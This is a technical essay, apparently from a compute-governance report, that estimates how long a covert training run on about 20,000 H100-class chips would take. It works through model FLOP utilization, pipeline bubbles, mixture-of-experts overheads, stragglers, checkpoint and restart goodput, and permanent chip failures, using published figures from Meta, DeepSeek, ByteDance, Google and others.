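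Smuggled chips belong to many owners, and most may be doing ordinary commercial work, so they are not the same as a covert cluster. *AI 2040*, a July 2026 scenario from the AI Futures Project in which the United States and China agree to slow AI development, estimates that a competent covert Chinese effort, begun a year before the deal, could hold 0.1 to 1.4 percent of the world's AI computing power (80 percent interval) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. The estimate assumes that the United States carries out the scenario's policies well. Larsen (2026), in *Plan A*, calls the modeling a best guess and says that team members had different intuitions about it.

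The number of covert chips these percentages imply depends on the world total, which is growing fast. Epoch AI's figures imply a world total of about 22 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, which would put the covert stock at 22,000 to 308,000. The scenario assumes about 200 million at the start of 2029, which would raise the covert stock to between 200,000 and 2.8 million. Even the declared stock is uncertain. In April 2026 Epoch AI corrected an accounting error that had inflated its world total by about 1 million H100-equivalents, more than its median estimate for all smuggled chips.

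The reference run's 20,000 chips are thus slightly below the bottom of the AI Futures Project's range, even when that range is applied to the 2025 stock. If the whole covert share worked on the reference run at the same utilization and goodput, the run would take 74 days with 22,000 H100-equivalents and 5 days with 308,000. The larger cluster would probably take longer than 5 days, because it would have to coordinate more chips and perhaps combine several types. But its utilization would have to fall from 40 percent to below 3 percent before it was as slow as the smaller one.

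## Utilization: how much of the rated speed training achieves

No large training run comes close to its cluster's combined rated speed, N × P. Reported values of utilization, U, range from about 20 to 55 percent. The reference run, on 20,000 H100s, would take 163 days at 20 percent and 59 days at 55 percent. Much of the spread reflects real differences between models, chips and software, but developers also calculate utilization in different ways.

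### Model and hardware FLOP utilization

Google introduced model FLOP utilization in 2022 with PaLM, a language model with 540 billion parameters. The measure counts only the operations that one forward and one backward pass require. Hardware FLOP utilization counts every operation the chips perform, so it is higher than model FLOP utilization when the software uses recomputation to save memory.

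*Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models* (2022) gives timings from Nvidia's engineers that show the difference. They ran a 530-billion-parameter model on 280 A100s, once repeating the whole forward pass and once repeating only the parts of attention that need a lot of memory and little arithmetic. The second version also shared memory between chips more efficiently.

| | Full recomputation | Selective recomputation |
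|---|---|---|
| Time per training step | 49.05 seconds | 37.83 seconds |
| Model FLOP utilization | about 43% | 56.0% |
| Hardware FLOP utilization | about 58% | 57.0% |

Nvidia gives the utilization figures for the selective version. The two figures for full recomputation follow from the step times and from its use of eight operations per parameter instead of six. The chips were about equally busy in both versions, but training with full recomputation would take 30 percent longer. The formula for T uses model FLOP utilization because C excludes recomputation. Using 0.58 for the slower version would make the predicted run about 25 percent too short.

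Older figures often overstate utilization. In *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM* (2021), Nvidia reported 52 percent of peak on 3,072 A100s, but that count included a repeated forward pass. Without it, the figure is about 39 percent. The "GPU utilization" shown by monitoring software is a different measure. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* (2026) explains that it can stay high while model FLOP utilization drops, because a chip waiting for data from its memory still registers as busy.

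### Calculating U from tokens per second

With a measured training speed, the calculation is short:

**U = (tokens per second × FLOP per token) / (N × P)**

DeepSeek's *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) reports that 2,048 H800s processed 272.8 billion tokens a day, or 3.16 million a second. At six operations per token for each of 37 billion active parameters, the cluster performed 7.0×10^17 useful FLOP/s. Its rated speed in BF16 is 2.03×10^18 FLOP/s, so U is 0.35.

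DeepSeek gives two higher utilization figures for the same training speed, 38.9 and 43.7 percent. Both include attention, which the 6ND rule omits. The lower figure counts only each token's comparisons with earlier tokens, while the higher one also counts comparisons with later tokens, which the model doesn't need. These unneeded comparisons are about half the total and add 47 teraFLOP/s per chip, so the needed half should account for about 47 as well. The lower figure corresponds to 385 teraFLOP/s, and subtracting 47 leaves 338, close to the 342 that the 6ND rule gives.

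All three values are usable if U and C follow the same rule. An analyst who takes C from the 6ND rule should use 0.35. Using 0.437 instead would make the predicted run 21 percent too short.

The rated speed per chip also depends on what is counted as a chip. Training logs in *HyperParallel-FSDP* (2026), from a Huawei Atlas 900 A3 system, imply a peak of about 353 teraFLOP/s per chip, a little under half the estimate for an Ascend 910C. The 910C contains two pieces of silicon in one package, and the software probably treats each as a separate chip. Multiplying 353 by the number of packages would therefore understate the cluster's peak speed by about half.

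### Waiting for memory

An H100 reads about 3.35 terabytes a second from its memory. To reach its rated 989 teraFLOP/s, it must do about 295 operations for every byte it moves. Adding two lists of 16-bit numbers moves six bytes per addition, which keeps the chip below 0.1% of its rated speed. Engineers call such work memory-bound. Multiplying large matrices is much more efficient, because the chip can use each number many times after loading it.

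Nvidia's *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) reports that matrix multiplication took about 70 percent of the execution time in training Llama 3's largest model, but under 50 percent for DeepSeek-V3. The work done in the remaining time adds little to the operation count.

Faster chips are harder to keep supplied with data. An A100 needs about 150 operations per byte read from memory to reach its rated speed, half as many as an H100. This is one reason the highest utilization figures come from older chips.

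### Dividing the model among chips

A frontier model is too large for one chip, so developers combine several ways of dividing the work. In data parallelism, each group of chips holds a copy of the model and processes its own share of the batch. The groups combine their corrections once per step, and can do much of this during the backward pass. When Nvidia went from one copy of its 530-billion-parameter model to eight copies on 2,240 chips, utilization fell only from 56.0 to 54.2 percent, even without overlapping the exchange with the backward pass.

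Tensor parallelism splits each matrix among several chips, which have to merge their partial results in every layer. Developers usually keep these chips within one server, where the links are fastest. Pipeline parallelism gives each group of chips some of the model's layers and passes intermediate results from group to group. Meta combined both methods with data parallelism to train Llama 3. It divided each matrix among 8 chips and the layers among 16 pipeline groups, and ran 128 copies of the model, for a total of 16,384 chips.

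A pipeline has idle time at the start and end of each step. The last group can't begin until results have passed through all the earlier ones, and the first group has to wait for the backward pass to return. Engineers call this idle time the pipeline bubble. They reduce it by cutting the batch into microbatches, so that several groups can work on different pieces at once. They can also give each group several thin slices from different depths of the model instead of one thick slice, which shortens the wait for the first results. The cost is

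**idle time / working time = (p − 1) / (v × m)**

where p is the number of pipeline groups, m the number of microbatches per step, and v the number of slices per group.

With 16 groups, 16 microbatches and one slice per group, the ratio is 15/16, so a step takes almost twice as long as it would without the bubble. Eight slices per group reduce the ratio to 15/128, or 12 percent. Doubling the microbatches to 32 then halves it to 6 percent.

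*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports that utilization fell from 43 to 41 percent when Meta doubled the cluster from 8,192 to 16,384 chips. Meta kept the total batch at 16 million tokens, so each copy of the model received 16 sequences per step instead of 32. The formula helps explain the drop. If each sequence was one microbatch and each group held eight slices, the larger bubble alone would lower utilization from 43 percent to just under 41.

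N and U are therefore linked, and adding chips to a run of fixed batch size shortens it less than proportionally. ByteDance's engineers found the same pattern. In *MegaScale* (2024), utilization for a 175-billion-parameter model fell from 59.1 to 55.2 percent as the cluster grew to 12,288 chips. *MegaScale-MoE* (2025) reports a drop from 32.5 to 27.9 percent for a 352-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model and attributes it to larger bubbles.

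Better scheduling can recover some of this time. *Zero Bubble Pipeline Parallelism* (2024) describes a schedule that nearly eliminated the bubble in tests on up to 32 A100s but needed about twice as much memory for intermediate results as the standard schedule. DeepSeek designed its own schedule, but its chips still spent 2.06 seconds of each 19.9-second step, about 10 percent, in the bubble.

### Why mixture-of-experts models use chips less well

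A mixture-of-experts model does little arithmetic for its size, but the chips have to store all its parameters. Developers therefore spread the experts across chips and send each token to the chips that hold its experts. The results have to come back before the next layer can start. Nvidia's engineers report that in a model like DeepSeek-V3, this traffic can take up to 60 percent of training time without optimization. Even after optimization, sorting and routing the tokens adds about 9 percent to the time for each layer.

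DeepSeek trained its V3 model without tensor parallelism. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the company spread the experts over 64 chips in eight servers and overlapped their traffic with computation. The overlap required up to 20 of the 132 processing units on each H800 to handle communication instead of arithmetic.

The router can also send too many tokens to some experts, so the chips holding those experts fall behind while others wait. *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025) describes how Huawei dealt with this by predicting which experts would be busy and moving them between chips during training. Together with better communication and memory management, this raised utilization from 18.9 percent on about 4,000 Ascend chips to 30.0 percent on about 6,000. At the old utilization, a given run would take 59 percent longer on the same chips.

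Nvidia's benchmarks of mixture-of-experts models avoid the problem by forcing the router to spread tokens evenly. Their results are therefore somewhat optimistic for real training, where the router has to choose suitable experts.

### Waiting for slow chips

Because the chips synchronize at every step, one slow participant, or straggler, can hold up thousands of others. The most detailed public evidence comes from *Understanding Stragglers in Large Model Training Using What-if Analysis* (Lin, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), which covers 3,079 pre-training jobs at ByteDance between January and May 2024, each with at least 128 chips. Using recorded start and finish times for individual operations, the researchers simulated how long each job would have taken if equivalent operations had all run at the same speed, and compared that with a simulation of the actual run.

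Stragglers slowed 42.5 percent of the jobs by at least 10 percent. They wasted 10.4 percent of the chip-hours across all the jobs, and at least 45 percent in the worst 1 percent of jobs. If the reference run lost the average share of its chip-hours to stragglers and its engineers could eliminate that loss, U would rise from 0.40 to about 0.45 and the run would take 73 days instead of 81.

Faulty machines explained most of the delay in only 1.7 percent of the slowed jobs, though those jobs took about three times as long as they should have. Uneven division of the work was a more common cause. The last pipeline group calculates the prediction error as well as running its layers, and in 39 percent of jobs this group accounted for at least half the delay. Differences in text length affected about 21 percent of jobs. One text of 32,000 tokens takes 32 times as much attention computation as 32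 texts of 1,000 tokens, so two microbatches with the same number of tokens can take very different times.

Another cause was garbage collection, in which a program pauses to free unused memory. If each process pauses at a different time, every pause delays the whole cluster. Developers can fix this by making all the processes pause together. Reflection, an American AI company, did so every 50 steps when training its Beam model.

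The slowdown did not clearly increase with the size of the job. Lin and colleagues suggest this is because engineers watch the largest jobs more closely and tune them better. This finding matters for a frontier run, although only 3.6 percent of the jobs used 5,000 chips or more. The study also covers a single company with an unusually well-tuned network, and it left out some kinds of straggler within tensor-parallel groups. Its 10.4 percent figure shouldn't be subtracted from a reported utilization, which already accounts for time lost to waiting.

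### What developers have reported

Adding up these losses from a chip's specifications gives only an imprecise estimate of utilization. Huawei's engineers built a detailed simulator of their own hardware, and it predicted that a pass through Pangu Ultra MoE would take 15.5 seconds, but it took 17.2. Outsiders know less about the hardware and are better off starting from measured values.

For runs that used FP8, the table gives utilization against both the 16-bit and FP8 ratings. Developers count attention operations differently, so differences of a few percentage points mean little.

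| Model or test | Date | Chips | Format | Share of 16-bit peak | Share of FP8 peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | V100s | 16-bit | 21% | – |
| Nvidia, trillion-parameter test | 2021 | 3,072 A100s | 16-bit | about 39% | – |
| PaLM | 2022 | 6,144 TPU v4s | BF16 | 46% | – |
| MegaScale, 175 billion parameters | Feb. 2024 | 12,288 of the A100 generation | 16-bit | 55% | – |
| Llama 3, 405 billion parameters | July 2024 | 8,192 H100s | BF16 | 43% | – |
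| Llama 3, 405 billion parameters | July 2024 | 16,384 H100s | BF16 | 38–41% | – |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Dec. 2024 | 2,048 H800s | mostly FP8 | 39% | 19% |
| Pangu Ultra | Apr. 2025 | 8,192 Ascends | 16-bit | over 50% | – |
| Llama 4 Behemoth | Apr. 2025 | 32,000, probably H100s | FP8 | 39% | 20% |
| Pangu Ultra MoE | May 2025 | about 6,000 Ascends | 16-bit | 30% | – |
| Nvidia, DeepSeek-V3 benchmark | Mar. 2026 | 1,024 H100s | FP8 | 37% | 19% |
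| Nvidia, DeepSeek-V3 benchmark | Mar. 2026 | 256 GB200s | BF16 | 34% | – |
| Nvidia, DeepSeek-V3 benchmark | Mar. 2026 | 256 GB200s | FP8 | 42% | 21% |
| Nvidia, DeepSeek-V3 benchmark | Mar. 2026 | 256 GB300s | FP8 | 49% | 25% |
| Beam | Nov. 2026 | 6,144 GB300s | BF16 | 21% | – |

The GPT-3 figure comes from Google's PaLM paper, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the figure for PaLM. Utilization more than doubled between GPT-3 and MegaScale, largely because engineers learned to overlap communication with computation. ByteDance credits this technique with a gain of 6.2 percentage points in a test on 256 chips. Utilization has not kept rising since then. Chips have become faster relative to their memory, and developers have moved from dense models, which use all their parameters for every token, to mixtures of experts.

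Huawei's two models show the effect of the second change. *Pangu Ultra* (2025) describes a dense model with 135 billion parameters, similar in design to Llama 3, for which Huawei reported utilization above 50 percent. Pangu Ultra MoE reached 30 percent a month later. Ascend chips can therefore achieve a high U on a suitable model.

Beam is the newest open-weight model in the table, and its utilization is the lowest since GPT-3's. It activates only 23.4 billion of its 501 billion parameters per token. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives 21 percent for steady running and 18 percent when the slow period after each restart is included. Reflection used a rating of 2,250 teraFLOP/s per chip. At Nvidia's figure of 2,500 per chip for the GB300 rack, the 21 percent would be 19 percent.

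Reflection also reports 13.7 percent utilization for later training on contexts of 32,000 tokens and 7.7 percent at 512,000. Part of that decline may come from Reflection leaving attention out of its count of computation. Attention was about 2 percent of the computation in pre-training but can be a much larger share when texts are long. Meta reported 38 percent utilization for Llama 3 at 131,072 tokens.

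### Why FP8 scores lower and finishes sooner

Nvidia benchmarked GB200 training in BF16 and FP8, using the same model and the same number of chips. In BF16, each chip achieved 857 useful teraFLOP/s, or 34 percent of its rating. In FP8 it achieved 1,048, but the FP8 rating is twice as high, so utilization fell to 21 percent. FP8 still processed 4,020 tokens a second per chip, compared with 3,298 in BF16, so a complete run would take 18 percent less time.

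The gain is well short of twofold because FP8 mainly speeds up matrix multiplication. If matrix multiplication takes half the time, doubling its speed saves at most a quarter of the total. For a dense model that spends 70 percent of its time on matrix multiplication, the maximum saving would be 35 percent. The remaining operations take as long as before and make up more of each step, which lowers utilization against the FP8 rating.

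Meta's Llama 4 announcement reported 390 teraFLOP/s per chip for Behemoth, the largest model in that family. If the chips were H100s, that is 20 percent of the FP8 peak, and almost the same useful speed per chip as Llama 3 achieved at 41 percent of the BF16 peak on 16,384 chips. FP8 seems to have roughly made up for the inefficiency of a mixture of experts.

The effect is larger with four-bit arithmetic. In tests on GB200s, *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) reports 18,812 tokens a second per chip in BF16, at 43.6 percent utilization, and 37,877 with the fastest FP4 method. The FP4 speed is 88 percent of the BF16 rating, but if the chip's FP4 rating is four times its BF16 rating, as on the B200, it is 22 percent of the FP4 rating. Judging from the reported speeds, the model had fewer than 10 billion parameters, so the result may not carry over to a frontier run. H100s can't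 benefit because they have no FP4 hardware.

### Do memory copies predict time better than FLOP?

The formula for T assumes that training time follows from the number of operations. But *Time Matters* (Inbar and Sernau, 2024) argues that FLOP predict time poorly and that the amount of data copied to and from memory predicts it much better.

The two Google DeepMind researchers timed thousands of small language models on Google's TPU v5 chips, training each for five minutes. They then fitted an equation of the form

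time per step = a × memory copies + b × FLOP + c

where a, b and c are constants. The equation explained 74 percent of the variation in speed, and memory copies alone did almost as well. The researchers concluded that models should be wider and have fewer layers, since such models train faster for the same number of parameters.

Their finding is plausible for the models they tested, but the largest had only 972 million parameters, and none was split across chips. When a chip multiplies a long batch of tokens by a square matrix of 16-bit numbers, it does about half as many operations per byte as the model's width. An H100 needs 295 operations per byte to reach full speed, so below a width of about 600, memory bandwidth limits its speed. Five of the eight widths in the speed tests were below that, whereas Llama 3's largest model has a width of 16,384. Inbar and Sernau found that their equation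 fitted larger models more closely, and they left splitting models across chips and testing models beyond a few hundred million parameters to future work.

Other researchers have found that FLOP predict time well for ordinary language models. In *Power Lines* (2025), doubling the number of parameters doubled the time per step. That evidence comes from Cerebras, whose wafer-sized chips have unusually fast memory, so it applies only partly to H100s. *Navigating Scaling Laws* (2023) notes that time and FLOP usually correlate closely, but that the relationship depends on whether memory or data loading is the bottleneck.

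The objection is stronger for other designs. *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields* (2025) warns that FLOP may understate the chip time that some models of forces between atoms need, because these models use chips poorly. Mixtures of experts are a milder case. If an expert receives only a few hundred tokens at a time, loading its parameters can take longer than the arithmetic. A lower U in the formula can account for this, but a U measured on a dense model may be too high for a mixture of experts.

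### A range for a competent team

A reasonable range for U is **0.30 to 0.50** for an experienced team training a large language model on uniform H100-class chips with fast links. U is measured here against the BF16 rating, even if the run uses FP8. Epoch AI considers this range typical of large runs, and the recent evidence supports it for these chips.

The lower end allows for a mixture-of-experts model trained in 16-bit arithmetic. Nvidia's H100 benchmark for Qwen3-235B, another such model, reached 32 percent in BF16 with artificially balanced experts, so a real run could easily be slightly lower. DeepSeek reached 35 percent with FP8, by the 6ND rule. It also processed about 9 percent more tokens per chip than Nvidia's later H100 benchmark of the same model, even though the H800 has slower links. A capable team writing software for one model can evidently outperform the chip maker's general-purpose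 tools.

The upper end is higher than any H100 figure in the table because it allows for a dense model trained in FP8, for which there is no published figure at frontier scale. If FP8 sped up Llama 3 as much as it sped up DeepSeek-V3 on GB200s, its utilization would rise from 43 percent to about 52. The theoretical maximum is higher still, but to reach it a team would have to run nearly all its matrix multiplication at full FP8 speed without adding other delays.

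Beam's 21 percent utilization is outside the range, and a less experienced team or a very sparse model could have equally low utilization. But sparse models also need less computation. By the 6ND rule, Beam's pre-training took only 3.3×10^24 FLOP, so combining its utilization with the C of a dense model would greatly overestimate how long a run takes.

The reference run takes 108 days at a utilization of 0.30 and 65 days at 0.50. The assumed 0.40 is close to what Meta achieved with a dense model in BF16 and probably with a mixture of experts in FP8.

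## Failures, restarts and chips that cannot be replaced

A fault in one chip can stop all the others, so a run on thousands of chips halts several times a day. Each time, it loses some finished work and takes minutes or hours to restart. Goodput, G, accounts for this lost time, and the reference run uses an assumed value of 0.90. Published values range from 0.97 at ByteDance and Google to 0.44 for an early Meta model. At those two extremes, the reference run would take 75 and 166 days.

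Permanent chip failures reduce N rather than G. Over a run of a few months, they matter much less than restarts, even if the owner can't replace any of the broken chips.

### Why larger clusters stop more often

If failures are independent, twice as many chips fail twice as often:

**mean time between interruptions (M) = one chip's mean time between interruptions / N**

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* has the best public record of interruptions. During 54 days of pre-training on 16,384 H100s, Meta counted 466. It had planned 47 of them, for firmware upgrades or changes to settings and data. The other 419 were unexpected and came about every 3.1 hours. The cluster ran for 21.2 million chip-hours, or about 51,000 per unexpected interruption. At the same rate per chip-hour, the reference run on 20,000 chips would stop about every 2.5 hours, or about 770 times in 81 days.

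Those 51,000 hours, almost six years, don't measure how long a chip lasts, because most interruptions leave the chip usable after a restart and many start elsewhere in the data center. The table compares Meta's log with one from a later job on about 32,000 GPUs, described in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026).

| Cause of unexpected interruption | Llama 3 | Later Meta job |
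|---|---|---|
| Faulty GPU | 148 (35%) | 50 (7%) |
| The GPU's main memory | 72 (17%) | 155 (23%) |
| Software bug | 54 (13%) | 48 (7%) |
| Network switch or cable | 35 (8%) | 36 (5%) |
| Unplanned maintenance of a server | 32 (8%) | 42 (6%) |
| Communication timeout | 7 (2%) | 61 (9%) |
| Silent data corruption | 6 (1%) | 37 (5%) |
| Devices on the server's internal (PCIe) links | not listed | 122 (18%) |
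| Everything else | 65 (16%) | 127 (19%) |
| Total | 419 | 678 |

Meta's paper attributes 30.1 percent of interruptions to faulty GPUs, and later articles repeat that figure, but 148 out of 419 is 35.3 percent. The count of 148 is probably right, because the counts for all 18 causes add up to 419, while the printed percentages add up to only 95.

The later job had 2.3 interruptions a day per 1,000 servers. At eight chips per server, that is one per 83,000 chip-hours, a clear improvement on Llama 3. Salpekar and colleagues credit the drop in faulty GPUs to fixing particular faults and quickly removing misbehaving chips. Silent data corruption, in which a chip returns a wrong result without reporting an error, was rarer but much harder to deal with. All 37 cases came from seven servers, and finding the cause took from several hours to several days.

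Smaller clusters provide a check on these rates. The survey *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024) gives figures for BLOOM, an open model from 2022, and OPT-175B, an early Meta model. *Unicron* (2024) reports the range of rates for typical groups of 128 GPUs at Alibaba, and *LLM360 K2* (2025) describes hardware problems "almost every week" on 480 GPUs. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) covers a Korean training cluster, which has the newest chips of these examples.

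| Cluster | Interruptions | Chip-hours per interruption | At that rate, 20,000 chips stop every |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM, 384 GPUs | 1–2 GPU failures a week | 32,000–65,000 | 1.6–3.2 hours |
| OPT-175B, 992 A100s | over 40 in two weeks | under 8,300 | 25 minutes or less |
| Alibaba, 128 GPUs | 1–7 a week | 3,100–21,500 | 9–65 minutes |
| K2, 480 GPUs | about 1 a week | about 81,000 | 4 hours |
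| Llama 3, 16,384 H100s | 419 in 54 days | 51,000 | 2.5 hours |
| Later Meta job, about 32,000 GPUs | 2.3 a day per 1,000 servers | 83,000 | 4.2 hours |
| Lablup, 504 B200s | 17 in 55 days | 39,000 | 2 hours |

The BLOOM and K2 rows count only hardware problems, so they slightly understate the failure rate. Even so, most of the clusters have rates within about a factor of two of Llama 3's, so its rate is a reasonable default. Lablup also notes that failures became more frequent with scale on Meta's two research clusters, which have about 24,000 A100s between them. The rate can be much higher, as it was for OPT-175B and during the worst weeks at Alibaba.

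### What each interruption costs

To avoid starting again from nothing, the training software regularly saves a checkpoint, a copy of the training state from which the run can resume. Interruptions then cost time in three ways. The chips may pause while the software saves each checkpoint, they have to repeat whatever they did after the last one, and they do nothing useful during the restart. If the pause lasts c, the interval between checkpoints is τ and a restart takes R, then

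**share of time lost ≈ c/τ + τ/(2M) + R/M**

The middle term has a 2 in it because a failure is equally likely at any point between two checkpoints, so on average it destroys half an interval's work. Frequent checkpoints increase the first term and reduce the second. The total is smallest when the derivative with respect to τ is zero, −c/τ² + 1/(2M) = 0, which gives the Young–Daly interval:

**τ = √(2cM)**

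At this interval, saving and repeated work cost the same amount of time, and together they take up √(2c/M) of the total.

Epoch AI's *Hardware failures won't limit AI scaling* applies the formula to Llama 3. A full checkpoint holds three four-byte numbers for each of the model's 405 billion parameters, or 4,860 gigabytes. Meta's storage can write two terabytes a second, so saving takes 2.4 seconds. With a failure about every three hours, the best interval between saves is just under four minutes, and 2.1 percent of the time is lost.

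That 2.1 percent excludes the restart. Epoch AI estimates that loading the checkpoint back onto all the chips would take about five minutes, adding another 2.8 percent. Meta reported more than 90 percent effective training time, its term for goodput, so an interruption of either kind took up less than 17 minutes on average.

For the reference run, with 2.5 hours between failures and the same storage, the best interval between checkpoints is 3.5 minutes. Saving checkpoints and repeating lost work then take 2.3 percent of the time. A ten-minute restart after each failure would take another 6.7 percent. G would then be just above 0.90, so the assumed value fits a cluster that fails as often as Meta's did and takes ten minutes to recover.

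Slower storage increases the loss only with the square root of the save time. If each save took 25 times as long, stopping the chips for a minute, the loss would be five times as large, or 11.5 percent. The owner would also have to save less often, about every 17 minutes.

By contrast, doubling the restart time, R, doubles the time lost to restarts, and R depends heavily on how quickly the operators can find the fault. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that a failure with a clear error message takes about a minute to detect and 2 to 15 minutes to trace to a machine. Some failures produce no message, and a job that hangs may sit idle for 30 or 60 minutes before the communication software times out. One hang took ByteDance's engineers more than an hour and a half to diagnose by hand, and a chip that occasionally miscalculated took over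 eight hours of testing to find.

Lablup's figures show why a recovery procedure that works on a small cluster can fail on a large one. Its median downtime was 3.3 hours when staff restarted the job by hand and 1.9 hours when software retried automatically. On 504 chips, with a failure every three days or so, a 3.3-hour stop costs only about 4 percent of the time. On 20,000 chips, the run would typically last 2.5 hours before the next stop, so it would be running only 43 percent of the time. (The calculation is M/(M + R), with M counted in running time. Dividing R by M would overstate the loss from long restarts, since a stopped run can't be interrupted again.)

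### Goodput in recent large runs

Developers have improved G mainly by recovering faster. Google's *Gemini* (2023) reports that goodput rose from 85 percent for earlier models to 97 percent in its largest training job, even though that job used far more chips. Google stopped relying on periodic checkpoints in storage. Epoch AI describes the alternative as keeping copies of each chip's state in the memory of other chips, so that a replacement can load it from there. Google expected silent data corruption to affect training every week or two, and kept spare machines running to take over from faulty ones.

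Training efficiency was slightly lower for a later Google model, Gemini 2.5, at 93 percent, according to *Gemini 2.5 tech report is out!* (Kellogg, 2025), a short summary of Google's report on the model. Google Cloud's *AI Hypercomputer* page (2026) advertises up to 97 percent on the company's newest chips, but this is a vendor's upper limit and so weak evidence for an average run.

ByteDance also reached up to 97 percent, over three months on 9,600 GPUs. When the cause of a failure is unclear, its system, ByteRobust, removes a whole group of suspect machines, typically eight when only one or two are faulty, and standby machines take over. ByteDance calculates that four standbys for every 1,024 machines are enough in 99 percent of cases. ByteRobust can also save a checkpoint after every training step with less than a 1 percent loss of training speed. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) links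 38,236 failures to the 9,600-GPU run, but ByteDance recorded roughly that many across 778,135 jobs on its whole platform.

Engineers sometimes stop a job deliberately to change its code or data, and these restarts made up 17 percent of incidents in ByteDance's records. Such stops can shorten a run overall. During two long runs, new code raised utilization by a factor of 1.25 for a dense model and 1.58 for a mixture of experts, and each update took about a minute.

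Meta's 32,000-GPU job had a G of 0.95 to 0.97. At its failure rate, that works out to five to eight minutes lost per interruption. By contrast, according to *ReviveMoE* (2026), Meta spent 56 percent of OPT-175B's training time dealing with failures, even though the run used fewer than 1,000 chips.

### Do failures limit the size of a run?

Adding chips makes failures more frequent, so at some size a cluster might spend all its time recovering. Epoch AI argues that this size is far larger than anyone could practically build. If each chip fails once in 50,000 hours and saving the training state takes 2.5 seconds, a cluster would need about 70 million GPUs before failures came as fast as it could save. Saving to other chips' memory would take 0.32 seconds and raise the limit to about 560 million. Larger clusters would also train larger models, which have more state to save but spread it over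 more chips. Allowing for this, Epoch AI still finds no practical limit.

The argument shows that saving checkpoints won't be the obstacle, but we can infer much less from it about restarting. At Epoch AI's failure rate, a million GPUs would have a failure every three minutes. If all of them had to stop and reload for five minutes after each failure, the run would make almost no progress.

Meta has run into this problem at a tenth of that size. Restarts get slower as clusters grow, partly because the chips have to set up their connections again, which took 17 seconds with 16,000 GPUs and about 200 seconds with 98,000. The whole restart took up to ten minutes. Salpekar and colleagues expect a failure every 18 minutes on 100,000 GPUs, so with ten-minute restarts G would be only 0.44. Counting the work repeated since the last checkpoint would lower it further.

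Their solution divides the cluster into 12 groups of 8,192 GPUs, each with its own copy of the model. When a chip fails, only its group restarts, and the other 11 continue after a short pause. In a test on 98,000 H100s, losing a group and bringing it back stopped the whole run for about three minutes instead of ten. In every 18 minutes, the cluster would then train with all 12 groups for eight minutes and with 11 for seven, so G would be 0.80. The researchers identified fixes that should halve the pause. In tests of small models on 256 GPUs, they found no lasting harm to model quality.

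The 18-minute figure implies one failure per 30,000 chip-hours, nearly three times the rate in Meta's own 32,000-GPU job. At that job's rate, 100,000 GPUs would have a failure every 50 minutes, and G would be about 0.80 even if each restart of the whole cluster took ten minutes. Epoch AI's conclusion that failures won't prevent larger runs therefore seems right, but only if developers keep making restarts faster or stop restarting the whole cluster after each failure, neither of which is necessary for a run on 20,000 chips.

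### A stock that shrinks

So far, every broken chip has had a replacement. If the owner can't get new chips, N falls as the run goes on. With a constant annual failure rate λ, the number still working after time t is

N(t) = N₀e^(−λt)

where N₀ is the number at the start. Adding up the chip-time delivered until the run ends at T gives N₀(1 − e^(−λT))/λ. The run needs N₀T₀, where T₀ is its length without losses. Setting the two equal gives

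**T = −ln(1 − λT₀)/λ ≈ T₀ × (1 + λT₀/2)**

The approximation holds when few chips fail during the run. A run that loses 2 percent of its chips takes about 1 percent longer, because most of the failed chips do part of their work before they break.

λ counts only permanent failures, and there is little data on them. In *Datacenter GPU service life can be surprisingly short*, an article for Tom's Hardware, Shilov gets about 9 percent a year from the Llama 3 log by treating all 220 GPU and memory faults as lost chips. Many of those chips probably worked again after a reset, so 9 percent is likely too high for a cluster like Meta's.

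*Terrestrial GPU Annual Failure Rate*, an anonymous compilation, estimates that about 4 percent of GPUs fail each year. One of its checks uses data from Delta, an American academic supercomputer. An H100 can replace a faulty row of memory with a spare, but this repair failed eight times in 146 days among 608 H100s on Delta. If each failed repair meant a lost chip, the annual rate for this fault alone would be 3.3 percent, though with so few cases the true rate could easily be anywhere from 1.4 to 6.5 percent.

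A commenter in a forum debate about covert AI projects suggested that most GPUs break after about five years of use. Half would fail in that time if λ were about 14 percent a year, compared with 36 percent of chips if λ were 9 percent and 18 percent if it were 4 percent. Shilov also reports an unnamed Google architect's estimate that data center GPUs last only one to three years. The blogger Goedecke doubts that estimate and cites evidence that they last longer. Amazon's cloud division said in February 2026 that it had never retired an A100 server, Google has eight-year-old chips in full use, and one academic cluster reportedly lost less than 20 percent of its GPUs in six years. This evidence is anecdotal, and a company that never retires a server may still replace chips inside it.

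Older hardware gives similar results. *SSH-Net* (2026) analyzes 19,319 GPUs from Titan, a US supercomputer that ran until 2019, and 22 percent of them had at least one of two serious faults. GPUs at the top of a cabinet failed sooner than those at the bottom. Temperature may explain part of this difference. If so, a badly cooled cluster would lose chips faster. An earlier paper, *A Spatially Correlated Competing Risks Time-to-Event Model for Supercomputer GPU Failure Data* (Min, Hong and colleagues, 2023), also studied how a GPU's position affected its lifetime.

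The claim that most GPUs fail within five years therefore looks too pessimistic, but nobody can rule it out for the H100. The chip went on sale in 2022, so none has been in use for that long, and failures may become more common with age.

The disagreement hardly matters for a run of 81 days. The table also includes a run of 2.2 years, the time the reference cluster would need to match Grok 4's computation.

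| Assumption about permanent losses | λ per year | 81-day run takes | 2.2-year run takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best estimate for lost chips | 0.04 | 81.4 days | 2.3 years |
| Every GPU and memory fault in the Llama 3 log is fatal | 0.09 | 82 days | 2.5 years |
| Half of all chips fail within five years | 0.14 | 82 days | 2.6 years |
| 4% of chips fail, and each takes its server with it | 0.32 | 84 days | 3.8 years |
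| 5% of hardware fails each month, with no repairs | 0.62 | 87 days | never finishes |
| 9% of chips fail, and each takes its server with it | 0.72 | 88 days | never finishes |

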